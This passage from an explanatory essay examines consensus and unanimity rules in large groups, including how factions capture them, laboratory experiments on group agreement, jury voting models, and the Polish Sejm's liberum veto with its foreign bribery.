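# Consensus decision-making in large groups: when it works and when it is captured

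## What consensus decisions are and how a group can lose control of them

In consensus decision-making, members of a group discuss a proposal, change it where they must, and adopt it once nobody maintains an objection. No single person rules the group, and there is usually no vote. Religious congregations, protest movements, trade negotiators, internet engineers and Wikipedia's volunteer editors all use some version of it. Defenders value it because a majority cannot override everyone else, and because people tend to carry out decisions they helped make. Critics say that it is slow, that one stubborn member can block a decision, and that a few people often make the decision while the group only appears to agree. These criticisms are stronger for larger groups, and their strength depends a good deal on the exact rule used.

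### One proposal, several rules

Suppose a housing cooperative of 100 members has to decide whether to install a new roof. By the end of the meeting, 70 members have said they want it, 22 have said nothing, and eight dislike it. Five of the eight would let the work go ahead anyway. The other three formally object because they expect the new gutters to flood the basement flats.

A simple majority needs 51 votes, so the roof passes. A supermajority is any larger share that the rules fix in advance. The roof would pass with a two-thirds threshold but not with three-quarters. Unanimity requires every participant to actively agree, so the roof fails. It would still fail if the three objectors dropped their objections, because 30 members would not have said yes.

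Under consensus, a proposal passes when no participant maintains a formal objection, and silence counts as acceptance. Each of the three objections is therefore a block, an objection that stops a proposal under the rules in force. If the three objectors agree to stand aside, the roof proposal passes with the same 70 supporters.

Under rough consensus, a proposal can pass despite remaining objections once the group has heard and answered them. The Internet Engineering Task Force explains this version in RFC 7282. If a surveyor shows that the drains can take the water, the chair can declare the roof approved even if three members still object. If nobody can answer the objection about the basement, even one objector is enough to stop it. Weighted voting gives participants different numbers of votes, set by money, tokens or treaty. If the cooperative counts votes by floor area, and the eight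 members who dislike the roof own shops covering 55 per cent of the building, they can vote it down even if everyone else supports it.

Krick (2017), in *The Myth of Effective Veto Power under the Rule of Consensus*, notes that decision theorists very often use "consensus" and "unanimity" interchangeably. The sociologist Philippe Urfalino distinguishes them in *The Rule of Non-Opposition*, where unanimity requires people's approval and consensus requires only their consent. Because no one counts votes under consensus, no one knows exactly how much support a decision has. Everyone may support it, or only a majority, or in extreme cases, as Krick observes, one party may have imposed it on the rest.

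Many groups also keep a fallback rule for settling the matter when consensus fails. In June 2014, for example, David Cameron, then British prime minister, threatened to veto the European Council's candidate for president of the European Commission. The Council fell back on a supermajority vote and approved the candidate, with Cameron and the Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, voting against. Krick concludes that a working fallback vote leaves no single member with real power to block a decision.

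### Where the practice comes from

The best-known model is the Quaker meeting. Quakers decide by the "sense of the meeting", which a clerk interprets without taking a vote. The clerk is a consensus caller, the person who declares whether the group has reached consensus. Quakers even chose representatives to their larger meetings this way, according to *Religion & Politics; Social Activism* (2021), a digest of Quaker writings.

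Protest movements adopted consensus for their own reasons. *Consensual decision-making* (Polletta, 2013) describes how the Southern black students who founded the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee in 1960 insisted on it because they feared that Northern students would use parliamentary manoeuvres to take over the organisation. *The Theology of Consensus* (L.A. Kauffman, 2015) dates the start of activist consensus to the Clamshell Alliance's 1976 campaign against the Seabrook nuclear plant. Polletta's example shows that activists used consensus earlier, though 1976 may well be when they began to copy the Quaker procedure in earnest. Diplomats, who represent states that dislike being outvoted, adopted a similar rule, which the World Trade Organization has put in writing.

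### The price of agreement

The standard account of how many people should have to agree comes from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists Buchanan and Tullock. They imagine a person choosing k, the number of a group's N members who must agree before the group acts. He chooses it before knowing which decisions will come up or which side he will be on.

Two costs depend on k. The first, C(k), is the harm a member expects from decisions that others take against his interests, and it falls as k rises. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* illustrates the case k = 1 with a town where any single resident can order road repairs at public expense. Everyone orders repairs to his own street, and everyone pays for far too many. When k equals N, C(k) is zero because each member can block any decision that would hurt him. The second cost, D(k), is the time and bargaining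 needed to reach agreement, and it rises with k. The best rule is the k that minimizes C(k) + D(k), the point where requiring one more person's agreement reduces the first cost by as much as it increases the second.

The cost of bargaining, D(k), rises faster as k, the number of members who must agree, approaches the size of the whole group. When k is low, the group can easily replace a member who demands too much for his support. Close to unanimity, there is nobody left to replace him with. The group then needs every member's consent, so each member can gain by holding out. Buchanan and Tullock think the cost of bargaining could approach infinity in a large group.

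They still treat unanimity as the ideal. In *The Rule of Unanimity* they call majority rule one practical expedient among many, justified only by the cost of reaching agreement, and they find nothing special about 51 per cent. The best k is close to N for decisions that could strip people of their property, and lower for routine business. They argue for stopping just short of N because of hold-outs. *The Costs of Decision-Making* gives the example of towns where owners of 20 per cent of the nearby property can stop an exception to the zoning rules. Getting 80 per cent to consent is far easier than getting everyone, because a stubborn owner who refuses a fair offer has to worry that too few neighbours will join him in refusing.

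Later work supports the idea that stopping short of unanimity loses little protection, except for a small dissident group, the kind of group that a right to block is supposed to shelter. In *The Value of Formalism*, Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013) simulated 100 voters: 35 who tended to lose from a proposal, 35 who tended to gain, and 30 in between. A voter's expected loss stayed level for thresholds below 45 votes, dropped steeply between 45 and 55, and was close to zero above 55. Requiring 95 votes protected the typical voter hardly better than requiring 60. The simulated voters never bargained or held out, so the model cannot test the half of the theory that concerns those behaviors.

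The oldest objection to unanimity is that it favours the status quo, because anyone who gains from present arrangements can block a change. In *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, Rae (1975) argues that universal consent is impossible because when members disagree, some must live with a result they did not accept, whether or not the group acts. In his view, unanimity seems a good rule only if imposing a policy on someone who does not want it does far more harm than denying a policy to someone who needs it. If the two harms are equal, a simple majority works best.

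Buchanan and Tullock argue that a minority that blocks a decision has not won. They imagine 100 people on a hayride who come to a fork in the road, where 74 want to go right and 26 want to go left, under a rule that requires 75 votes. The wagon stops, so the 26 don't get to go left either. This argument is convincing unless some people prefer to stay where the wagon has stopped. Buchanan and Tullock respond that if a change benefits the winners more than it harms the losers, the winners can pay the losers to accept it. But then people who hold a privilege are paid to give it up, and negotiating the payment requires the same bargaining that made unanimity unworkable in a large group.

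The model also depends on members being unable to foresee which side they will be on, and Buchanan and Tullock concede that it fails where permanent blocs exist. Members of a bitterly divided group need the protection of a near-unanimity rule, but the bargaining it requires is too difficult for them. The rule is practical in a group of similar people, who have little need of it.

### What size does to agreement

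Unanimity is harder to reach in larger groups. Suppose each member accepts a proposal with probability 0.95, independently of the others. A group of ten would accept it unanimously about 60 per cent of the time, but a group of 100 would do so only about 0.6 per cent of the time. At least 90 of the 100 would accept it about 99 per cent of the time.

| Rule for 100 members | Acceptances required to pass | Refusals required to block | Chance of passing |
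|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 | 50 | almost 100% |
| Two-thirds | 67 | 34 | almost 100% |
| Nine-tenths | 90 | 11 | 99% |
| Unanimity | 100 | 1 | 0.6% |

Consensus passes proposals much more often than unanimity here because silence counts as acceptance. If only one unwilling member in ten would formally object, each member lets the proposal through with probability 0.995, and 100 members let it through about 61 per cent of the time. When it passes, the same five or so people still dislike it but have kept quiet.

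Independence is a strong assumption, since people in one group share information, interests and friends. Suppose the 100 members fall into ten blocs of ten, and the members of each bloc always make the same decision. A proposal now gets unanimous support 60 per cent of the time, as it would in a group of ten. Under the nine-tenths rule it passes about 91 per cent of the time, slightly less often than before, because two unwilling blocs are enough to defeat it.

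Discussion changes each member's chance of refusing. Members can amend the proposal until fewer people mind it, but to give 100 members the same chance of unanimity that ten had, discussion must cut each member's chance of refusing from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Discussion can also work by pressure, which looks the same as persuasion from outside. Krick describes how objecting becomes harder as a group seems to converge, so doubters fall silent and others take their silence to mean that no doubts remain.

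A group that refuses a proposal can also wait for a better one. The discussion paper *On the Optimal Majority Rule* models this situation and finds that large committees wait too long if they require unanimity, but accept poor proposals if they require too small a majority. In the model, the best threshold equals the probability that a given member gets more than the average benefit from a proposal.

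### Capture

Capture means lasting or decisive control of a group's decisions by a few participants, for their own ends and against the purpose of the procedure. A member who talks a cooperative out of roof work with a good argument about drains is persuading it, even if she does so every year. A treasurer whom the members elected and can dismiss is leading it. Leadership is compatible with consensus, as in Polletta's example of faith-based community groups that use consensus to train leaders and keep them accountable. Deadlock is a failure to reach any decision, which leaves the existing state of affairs in place. It may come from honest disagreement with nobody in control. But if a few people who benefit from the existing state of affairs can deliberately cause deadlock whenever it suits them, that is also capture.

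The decision rule determines how hard it is to pass or block a measure. If a measure needs the support of k out of N members to pass, N − k + 1 members can block it. In a group of 100 that requires unanimity, anyone who wants to obstruct a measure needs to convince, frighten or bribe only the most susceptible member, while anyone who wants it passed must win over all 100, including the most resistant. A small faction will therefore find unanimity more useful for defending an advantage or extracting a concession than for imposing something new. A low k makes measures easier to pass and harder to block, so a small faction will find it more useful for imposing something new than for defending what it has.

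The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group whose members each have much at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little. Suppose a rule costs each of 1,000 members $10 and gives two of them $3,000 each. The group as a whole loses $4,000, but an ordinary member has little reason to spend a weekend fighting the rule to save $10, especially since he would benefit just as much if someone else fought it. The two who gain can afford to hire people to defend it.

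The most direct way to capture a consensus decision is to buy a block: an interested party pays a member to refuse a proposal for reasons unrelated to its effect on that member. Paying for consent is not corrupt in itself. Buchanan and Tullock rely on it, as when a smoky factory's neighbours and owners strike a deal that leaves both better off.

Packing means bringing in new members or voters to swing one decision. If a group opposes a proposal 55 to 45, adding eleven supporters will pass it 56 to 55 by majority vote. Under unanimity, those eleven couldn't pass it because the original opponents could still block it, but a single newcomer could block any proposal. Rough consensus should resist packing because it depends on the strength of the objections rather than the number of people on each side, but only if the consensus caller ignores those numbers.

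This makes the person who declares consensus worth capturing. Krick points out that some chairs will treat mumbling and frowning as opposition, while others will recognise only a well-argued case. A biased chair can therefore find consensus where there is none, or overlook it where it exists. Controlling the agenda influences decisions earlier and is less noticeable. Someone who decides which proposals come up, in what order and how late in the evening may never have to override anyone.

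A group without official chairs or agendas has the same problem. The feminist writer Jo Freeman (2019) drew on the "leaderless" groups of the women's liberation movement in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from the early 1970s that the magazine *Jacobin* reprinted. She argued that every group has an informal structure and can choose only whether to have a formal one as well. In her account, the informal structure is the basis for elites, and a group that officially has no leaders has no means of limiting what those elites do. Her remedy, quoted in FLOSS Manuals' *Collaborative Futures*, was to make the rules of decision-making open and formal. She did not expect this to abolish cliques, only to give other members a way to challenge them. Polletta reports that many later activists took the advice, using trained facilitators and meetings of delegates from smaller groups.

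It has not worked everywhere. Foale (2025), in *Consensus decision making sucks*, looks back on about 20 years in activist groups and describes a typical festival committee. About 30 people come to the first meeting, three to five of them talk, and within weeks two or three are running things. Foale now advises against planning to grow a group past about five. This is one organiser's memory, and people who drift away from a committee are not always driven out. Still, it closely fits Freeman's account, which most of these groups had supposedly read.

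Unequal voting weights give some participants more control openly, through the rules. This isn't necessarily capture, since members may have agreed that those who contribute more should have more say. But a few large holders could combine their votes, or someone could buy more votes. A holder's share of the votes is also a poor guide to its voting power, meaning how often its vote can change the outcome.

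Low turnout has a similar effect without anyone changing the rules. In an organisation of 10,000 where 300 people vote, 151 can decide the outcome. The usual safeguard is a quorum, the minimum number of voters needed for a decision to count, but this can let opponents block a proposal by not voting. With a quorum of 350, a proposal with 300 supporters and 80 opponents passes if all 380 vote, but fails if the opponents stay at home.

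## Laboratory experiments on agreement in groups

Calculations of how likely a large group is to accept a proposal treat each member as deciding alone. In a laboratory, researchers can let people watch one another, pay them to agree, and record who gives way. *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks* (Kearns, Judd and colleagues, 2009) describes experiments of this kind, in which 36 students at the University of Pennsylvania tried to agree on one of two colours. If each student had tossed a coin to choose, all 36 would have matched about once in 34 billion attempts. The students reached agreement in 55 of 81 runs (68 per cent), and the successful runs took 44 seconds on average.

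### Who gives way when everyone must agree

Each student controlled one point in a network and could switch between red and blue as often as they liked. They saw only the colours of their immediate neighbours. Nobody earned anything unless all 36 students showed the same colour within a minute. Kearns and colleagues call this consensus, but the rule was really unanimity, because silence did not count as acceptance. The payments also gave players reasons to disagree. A player with a weak preference earned $1.25 if the group settled on their preferred colour and $0.75 if it settled on the other, while a player with a strong preference earned $1.50 or $0.50.

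Every network had about 101 links, arranged in different ways. In 54 runs half the players preferred each colour, and 31 of these runs succeeded. The groups succeeded in 11 of 27 runs when the links were placed at random, and in 20 of 27 when a few players had far more links than the rest. It also helped if the two camps could see each other. When most links ran between the camps, 14 of 18 runs succeeded, compared with 17 of the other 36. Kearns and colleagues think that players who could see the opposition tried its colour sooner. People may understand that seeing the other side helps. *Humans strategically avoid connecting to others who agree* describes a later colour game in which players who could choose their own links avoided people who already shared their view, which kept the network from splitting into camps.

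In the other 27 runs, a minority of six, nine or 14 players preferred one colour and held the best-connected positions. Twenty-four of these runs succeeded, all with the minority's colour. Typically, the players moved quickly towards the majority's colour at first, then the well-connected minority got them to switch. A computer assigned the positions at random before each run, so the minority did not win by being cleverer or more persuasive.

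Kearns and colleagues add that such a well-connected minority can make agreement easier, but the evidence for this is weaker. In networks of the same kind, 20 of 27 runs succeeded without the minority and 24 succeeded with it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Groups also agreed more often when only one camp had strong preferences. They succeeded in 22 of 27 runs when one camp had strong preferences and the other weak ones, compared with 14 of 27 when both had strong preferences. The camp that cared more won 18 of those 22 successful runs. Players who stuck to their own colour while their neighbours showed the other one tended to earn more over the session, but even the top earner gave way in 27 of the 55 successful runs.

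Only five of the 26 failures came from lone hold-outs, the people Buchanan and Tullock worried about, who defied all their neighbours for more than the last two seconds. In the rest, the players who would not switch mostly had a neighbour on their side. But nobody in this game profited from deadlock, as somebody often does in a real organisation. A hold-out could gain at most a dollar and risked earning nothing.

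### How a quarter of a group changed a convention

A minority can also win without good connections. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) gave everyone equally good connections and varied only the number of people who refused to give in. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the players met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Each player gained 10 cents if the two names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Players saw only their own choices and their partners', and there was no vote or announcement, but each group soon settled on one name.

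Then confederates, people working for the experimenters, all began typing a different name and never stopped. In five groups they made up less than a quarter of the players and failed to change the convention. By the last round, on average, only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name. In the other five groups the confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and between 72 and 100 per cent of the other players adopted the new name. One group in which the confederates failed differed from its successful counterpart by a single confederate.

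A simple model explains why the change is so abrupt. In it, each ordinary player types whichever name he has met most often in his last 12 encounters, a rule that correctly predicted about 80 per cent of real choices. If confederates make up 15 per cent of his encounters, the chance that their name came up in most of the last 12 is about 1 in 1,500. At 25 per cent, the chance is about 1 in 70. Each player who switches then makes others more likely to switch.

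In the simulations, the tipping point stayed at about 24 per cent for groups of 1,000 to 100,000. A committed quarter of the members could therefore tip a large group as well as a small one, but organising 25,000 people out of 100,000 is much harder than organising five out of 20.

Centola, Becker and colleagues stress that the figure of 25 per cent is not a law. In the model in their *Supplementary Materials* (2018), the tipping point is 40 per cent if players remember their last 100 encounters, and below 10 per cent if they like the new option twice as much as the old one. A minority could still win in the model when players liked the old option twice as much. In the experiment, the two names were equally good, nobody cared which one prevailed, and there was no proposal to object to. The result is therefore better evidence about a group's habits, such as how its members talk to each other,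 than about its formal decisions.

### A minority that knows more

A minority can also lead a group to a better answer. In *Best-of-n decision making by human groups* (Coucke, Dorigo and colleagues, 2026), groups of seven to ten university students steered small bulldozers around a virtual field with four circular sites. The players could watch each other move but not talk. They had 100 seconds to gather on the largest site and earned a reward only if they all did, with a larger reward for a faster decision.

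The groups agreed in 469 of 554 runs and chose the largest site in 412 of those, so about one agreement in eight was wrong. Agreement took 36 seconds on average when players could see the size of every site from a distance, and 73 seconds when they had to go up to a site to see its size. In the hardest version of the second task, groups did only slightly better than the one in four expected from guessing.

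In some runs, two players saw an arrow above the largest site. The others did not know who had seen it, or whether anyone had. These groups succeeded 98 per cent of the time. The informed players stayed with the crowd less and more often went straight to a site. One of them left the right site, drove up to the majority on the wrong one and then drove back, and the others gradually followed. Groups still took longer when the sites were close in size, which suggests that the uninformed players were judging for themselves.

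Two players in a group of seven to ten is close to Centola's quarter, but everybody in this game wanted the same thing, so two players who knew the answer and shared it were leading the group rather than capturing it. Coucke and colleagues did not test two misinformed or self-interested players, who could have moved just as confidently. When all the sites were visible, players were more willing to follow others if the sizes were hard to tell apart, so a misleading minority might have the most influence where others are least able to check.

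### Why unanimous juries might convict the innocent

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) argues that, in theory, requiring a unanimous verdict can make a jury more likely to convict an innocent defendant, though most people would expect the rule to protect the innocent. The argument concerns jurors who vote by secret ballot. Unlike the students with the bulldozers, they cannot see one another's choices and change their own.

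In the jury model, all the jurors want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Each juror has a private impression of the evidence, called a signal, which is right more often than not. The jurors vote once, at the same time, without comparing signals. The defendant goes free unless every juror votes guilty. The most important assumption is that a juror votes for whatever makes the right verdict most likely, even if that means voting against his own signal.

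If a jury of 12 must be unanimous to convict, one juror's vote changes the verdict only when the other 11 have all voted guilty. He should therefore vote as if they had, and if they followed their signals, their votes are strong evidence of guilt. If guilt and innocence were equally likely to begin with, and each signal is right 70 per cent of the time, a guilty signal is 7/3 times as likely when the defendant is guilty as when he is innocent. Eleven guilty signals multiply the odds of guilt by (7/3)^11, and the juror's own signal of innocence divides them by 7/3. The odds of guilt are then (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1, so the juror should ignore his own signal and vote guilty.

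But every other juror can reason the same way, and if they all voted guilty regardless of their signals, he could learn nothing from the other 11 guilty votes. In the model, jurors with a guilty signal therefore vote guilty, and those with an innocent signal vote guilty just often enough that both votes look equally good to them. If jurors want to convict whenever guilt is more likely than not, those with an innocent signal vote guilty 82 per cent of the time. The jury then convicts 21 per cent of innocent defendants and acquits 48 per cent of guilty ones. If seven votes out of 12 were enough to convict, jurors could follow their signals, and the jury would convict 4 per cent of innocent defendants and acquit 12 per cent of guilty ones.

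The table gives the chance of convicting an innocent defendant in juries of three sizes. The majority rule requires two of three votes, four of six or seven of 12.

| Jurors | Majority rule | Unanimity, jurors follow their signals | Unanimity, jurors vote strategically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 2.7% | 14% |
| 6 | 7% | 0.07% | 19% |
| 12 | 4% | under 0.0001% | 21% |

The usual intuition about unanimity is correct in the third column, where jurors follow their signals, but in the last column adding jurors makes wrongful convictions more likely. These rates depend heavily on how sure jurors want to be before convicting. If they must be 90 per cent sure, a strategic jury of 12 convicts about 0.5 per cent of innocent defendants but frees 86 per cent of guilty ones.

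Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the argument on juries of three and six, under majority and unanimity rules, with and without discussion. They found strategic voting, as the theory predicts: under unanimity, a large fraction of jurors voted guilty even though their own signal pointed to innocence. Yet the juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. When signals are 70 per cent accurate, the model predicts this result for juries of three but not for juries of six.

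Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both results by assuming that people make mistakes, but make them less often when the consequences are worse. Under unanimity, a single mistaken vote to acquit prevents a conviction, whether the defendant is innocent or guilty. The argument therefore describes individual jurors' reasoning better than it predicts juries' verdicts. In *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, jurors who voted one after another behaved quite differently from jurors who voted at the same time, although in theory unanimity has the same perverse effect in both cases.

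### What talking changes

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model leaves out the discussion real jurors have before they vote. If jurors all want the right verdict and tell each other what they think, nobody has to guess what the other votes mean. Coughlan's reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, adds communication to the model and, separately, the possibility of a mistrial. In each case he finds conditions under which jurors do best to vote honestly, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

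Gerardi and Yariv go further in *Deliberative Voting*. In their model, discussion makes a large class of rules short of unanimity equivalent, in that the same outcomes are possible under all of them. Roughly, people who have talked a matter through can all vote the same way, so it hardly matters whether the rule requires 51 per cent or 80, because one member voting differently would not change the result. Unanimity is the exception because a single dissenter can still change the result.

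Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, in groups whose members had common interests and in groups whose members did not. The rules led to clearly different results when members could not talk, but discussion shrank those differences considerably and made the groups' decisions more efficient under every rule. This is probably the most useful finding in this section for anyone designing a procedure, since it implies that the exact threshold matters less where members can talk freely before they vote.

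Discussion can also harm a group's decision if too many people listen to the same person. *Swing voters curse in social networks* (2016) models groups in which uninformed voters follow the experts they hear. If some experts have a much larger audience than others, a wrong expert can swing the vote, and the group does worse than it would without discussion. Two laboratory experiments supported the model's main comparisons. The well-connected minority in Kearns's networks had the same advantage, but the question in those experiments had no right answer.

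It is uncertain how much discussion changes the outcome in real jury rooms. *A Jury of One* reviews studies of real trials, which confirm that the first ballot is strongly related to the final verdict. Kalven and Zeisel concluded in *The American Jury* that deliberation was not a significant factor. This pattern does not show why the majority usually wins. The majority may have the better case, or the dissenters may get tired of disagreeing.

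### When deadlock prevents mistakes

Feddersen and Pesendorfer treat a failure to agree as an acquittal, which can be the wrong verdict. In many other groups, deadlock means that nothing happens. Winklmayr, Kao and colleagues (2020), in *The wisdom of stalemates*, simulated such groups, with three to 200 members choosing between a right and a wrong option. Each member starts with an opinion that is a little more likely to be right than wrong. The program picks members at random, one at a time, and each adopts the majority opinion among their neighbours, usually five. Some groups reach agreement, but others get stuck because neighbours who share an opinion reinforce it in each other.

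The groups that agreed were right more often than groups that took a simple majority vote at the start. Groups tended to agree if they began with a lopsided split and to get stuck if they began close to an even one. Since opinions lean towards the truth, a lopsided split usually favours the right answer. For example, if 51 members are each right 55 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right about 76 per cent of the time. If the group acts only when at least 31 members start on the same side, it is right about 94 per cent of the times it acts.

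The benefit is larger when members share a source of information. Suppose that, on average, 60 per cent of members judge for themselves and are right 60 per cent of the time. The rest all repeat one news report, which is right 55 per cent of the time. When the report is correct, about 76 per cent of members start out right. When it is false, about 64 per cent start out wrong. A large group that takes a majority vote will follow the report either way, so it is right only about 55 per cent of the time. But members are more evenly split when the report is false, so a group is more likely to get stuck in that case.

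However, Winklmayr and colleagues measured accuracy only among groups that reached agreement. In the example with 51 members, the group acts only about a quarter of the time, so it reaches the right decision in about 25 per cent of all cases, down from 76 per cent with a majority vote. That trade-off suits fish deciding whether to leave a shelter, but not a committee facing a flood. Winklmayr and colleagues mostly assume that deadlock is harmless, though a preliminary analysis suggests that some deadlock can be worthwhile even when it does some harm. A deadlocked group can also gather new information and try again, and in most of the simulations two or fewer further attempts were enough.

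If a group agrees quickly because everyone is watching the same few people, its agreement is weaker evidence that it is right. Simulated networks with a few highly connected members rarely got stuck, so deadlock did little to improve their accuracy. Kearns's students also agreed most readily in networks of that shape.

### From paid games to institutions

Experiments like these make it easier to isolate causes. In a real organisation, well-connected members are often also richer, more experienced or more often right, and it is hard to tell which of these advantages won them the argument. Kearns and colleagues could assign connections at random, and Centola and colleagues could change the size of a committed minority while keeping its message the same.

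The drawback of this control is that the experimenters settle in advance most of what real groups fight over. They choose the members, so nobody can fill the meeting with supporters. A computer registers agreement, so there is no chair to win over. Kearns and colleagues also reshuffled the positions and scrambled the colours before every run, so that the students could not settle on one colour for the whole evening. This also ruled out giving way now in return for a favour later, which is a common way of reaching agreement in standing bodies.

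The stakes are also small. Kearns's students earned about $53 each for several hours of play, and a player who lost a run still got paid. It would be unwise to apply the 68 per cent success rate, or Centola's 25 per cent, to a parliament where a law could take land from some members. Field experiments in villages are closer to that situation because they test procedures on decisions that people have to live with.

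## The Polish parliament's single-member veto

From the later seventeenth century, any deputy in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, could end a session by objecting, which also cancelled the laws the session had already agreed. This right was called the liberum veto, or "free veto", and in the eighteenth century foreign courts paid to have it used. The Sejm decided on taxes, armies and land, and the king, whom the nobles elected, could not make laws without it. The Commonwealth united Poland and Lithuania in 1569 and lasted until 1795, when its neighbours took the last of its territory.

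### How one objection could end a session

The Sejm consisted of the king, a Senate of bishops and high officials, and a Chamber of Deputies, whom nobles elected at local assemblies called sejmiks. A few towns sent observers. Ordinary sessions met every two years for about six weeks and could run longer only if the deputies consented.

Each sejmik gave its deputies instructions. *Between Liberty and Crisis* (Perłakowski, 2021) explains that some deputies could accept what the king and Senate proposed outright, while others could accept it only on conditions. *Uwagi na marginesie książki Michała Zbigniewa Dankowskiego Liberum veto* (Lewandowska-Malec, 2025) finds that most instructions told deputies only to try to achieve a goal, so a sejmik judged them on their efforts. The sejmiks were strict mainly about the level of taxes, which left deputies room to bargain on most other subjects.

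The deputies did not vote. Their chairman, the marshal, acted as consensus caller and looked for a middle course when they disagreed. At the end of the session, the king, senators and deputies heard the drafts read out and adopted what nobody opposed. Because silence counted as acceptance, this was closer to consensus than to unanimity, the term historians usually use. From 1678 the marshal had to swear to ask three times whether anyone objected.

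The laws of a session formed a single whole, and each deputy answered to his sejmik for all of them. This probably helped bargaining at first, since a region that accepted a tax in return for something else would not want the Sejm to pass only the tax. In 1611 the Sejm could still drop some measures after objections and pass the rest. From the middle of the century, an objection to one item defeated all of the session's laws. A deputy who disliked a tax could therefore block a court reform he did not oppose.

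### From bargaining to broken sessions

The great majority of Sejm sessions before 1652 ended successfully. According to Lewandowska-Malec, the Sejm managed this by postponing disputes to the next session and sometimes passing laws that applied only in the regions whose deputies had agreed to them. Deputies took little notice when others threatened to leave, even when the threat came from a whole province's delegation. ldkistorija.lt's *Liberum veto* describes the main principle of these meetings as the minority joining the majority, and some dissenters joined because the others had frightened them.

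A single deputy could already cause trouble in 1650, when Stanisław Chrząstowski, a Calvinist, cited his instructions and promised not to take part in any business, especially national defence, until the Sejm dealt with the grievances of religious dissenters.

In 1652 Władysław Siciński, a deputy from Upytė in Lithuania, objected to extending the session beyond its legal limit, then left and did not return. The marshal, Andrzej Maksymilian Fredro, accepted the objection as valid. Lewandowska-Malec thinks his mistake was to accept it after Siciński had left. Colleagues can argue or bargain with an objector only if he stays. Fredro may not have seen it as a mistake, because in 1660 he published a defence of the right to object as a minority's protection against a reckless majority.

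Later sessions strengthened the right. From 1666 the marshal had to suspend business whenever a deputy objected, until the objector relented, while the session's six weeks kept running. In 1669 a deputy broke up a session before its time had run out, and in 1688 a session collapsed before it had even elected a marshal. Some nobles tried to disallow objections that served only a private interest, but they failed too. In Lewandowska-Malec's view, the veto was so closely tied to freedom of speech that there was almost no chance of removing it.

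### How many sessions failed

Historians generally count a session as broken if it ended without passing laws, whether or not anyone formally vetoed it. Stachurka (2023), in *Sejmy pacyfikacyjne i ich miejsce w ustroju Rzeczypospolitej*, therefore excludes the sessions of 1698 and 1735, which never recovered from their suspension, from a study of the Sejm's effects.

| Period | Sessions that passed no laws |
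|---|---|
| Before 1652 | a small minority |
| John III Sobieski, 1674–1696 | about half |
| Augustus II, 1697–1733 | 10 of 18 |
| Augustus III, 1735–1762 | 13 of 14 |
| All sessions, 1573–1763 | 53 of about 150 |

The historian Jacek Jędruch blamed the veto for 32 of the 53 failures. Others had different causes, such as in 1728, when the king was too ill to hold a session. In 1738, 1740, 1746 and 1748 the deputies sat for about six weeks and passed nothing, because opponents could draw out the debates until time ran out. The session of 1762, by contrast, lasted four days.

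Some sessions are hard to classify. The one that opened in 1712 passed laws, adjourned, and broke up after reconvening. Perłakowski describes the session of 1718 first as broken on Russia's orders and later as a success. The totals come from older work and may also need revision. *Chronologia sejmów Rzeczypospolitej Obojga Narodów (1569–1793)* (Lewandowska-Malec, 2024) reports that twelve historians have since redone the standard catalogue of sessions. But no plausible recount would change the contrast between the years before 1652 and the reign of Augustus III.

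### Foreign money and magnate quarrels

In the later seventeenth century, France, Austria and Brandenburg-Prussia bribed influential senators to support or oppose particular measures. Kosińska notes in *Liberum veto jako narzędzie wpływu obcych mocarstw na sprawy Rzeczypospolitej* that breaking up sessions was not yet a goal in itself. Russia at first wanted sessions to succeed because it needed the Sejm to approve an alliance against Sweden and, in 1710, Augustus II's return to the throne.

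Russia changed its policy in 1718, when Augustus II tried to free himself from its control. Tsar Peter I ordered his diplomats to break up the session at any cost. They spent heavily on bribes to deputies but failed, because the king and the nobles were united. Russia then promised to support magnates, the owners of the largest estates, in their quarrels with the king. It also built a network of paid agents. Kosińska puts the bribery budget at about 20,000 roubles in each year that a Sejm met, plus furs, jewels and other presents. Some of those Russia paid obstructed the debates, and others broke up the session. Since one objection was enough to end a session, Russia did not have to bribe many people. The next three sessions, in 1719–20, 1720 and 1722, all failed.

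Prussia helped with money and let Russia hide its part. Between 1720 and 1764 the two courts made seven treaties confirming their joint policy of keeping the Commonwealth weak and its constitution unchanged. France joined them in breaking sessions in 1729, hoping that its candidate would succeed Augustus II. Bribery did not always work. Russia and Prussia failed again in 1724 and 1726. According to Perłakowski, the 1726 attempt failed because their envoys did not cooperate.

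Magnates also broke sessions for reasons of their own. In 1702 Kazimierz Pac, a supporter of the powerful Sapieha family, did so because the king had passed him over for a court office. In 1746 deputies backed by Antoni Michał Potocki, a provincial governor, drew out the debates and then refused to continue by candlelight. In 1754 the Czartoryski family, leaders of the reform party, wrecked a session because they feared it would annul a division of estates that had benefited them. Stanisław Poniatowski, whose family belonged to the same party, broke up the session of 1762 and became king two years later. In *Liberty's Double-Edged Sword*, McKenna blames the Commonwealth's fall on political leaders who exploited its civil liberties.

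The evidence for organised bribery is strong, but it rarely shows what a particular deputy would have done without the money. In 1719–20, for instance, Russia and Prussia found allies in the army's commanders, who already resented the king because reforms in 1717 had reduced their powers.

Some of the best-known stories rest on weaker evidence. There is no evidence that Siciński acted on the orders of the magnate Janusz Radziwiłł in 1652, though historians have speculated that he did. Popular histories also say that the Russian envoy surrounded the "Silent Sejm" of 1717 with soldiers and forbade anyone to speak. Perłakowski argues in response that the negotiators had shut the envoy out of the final talks, and that the session included speeches, discussion and even some vetoes. The session gave the army a permanent budget, and he considers it the most important reform of the period.

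### The confederated Sejm

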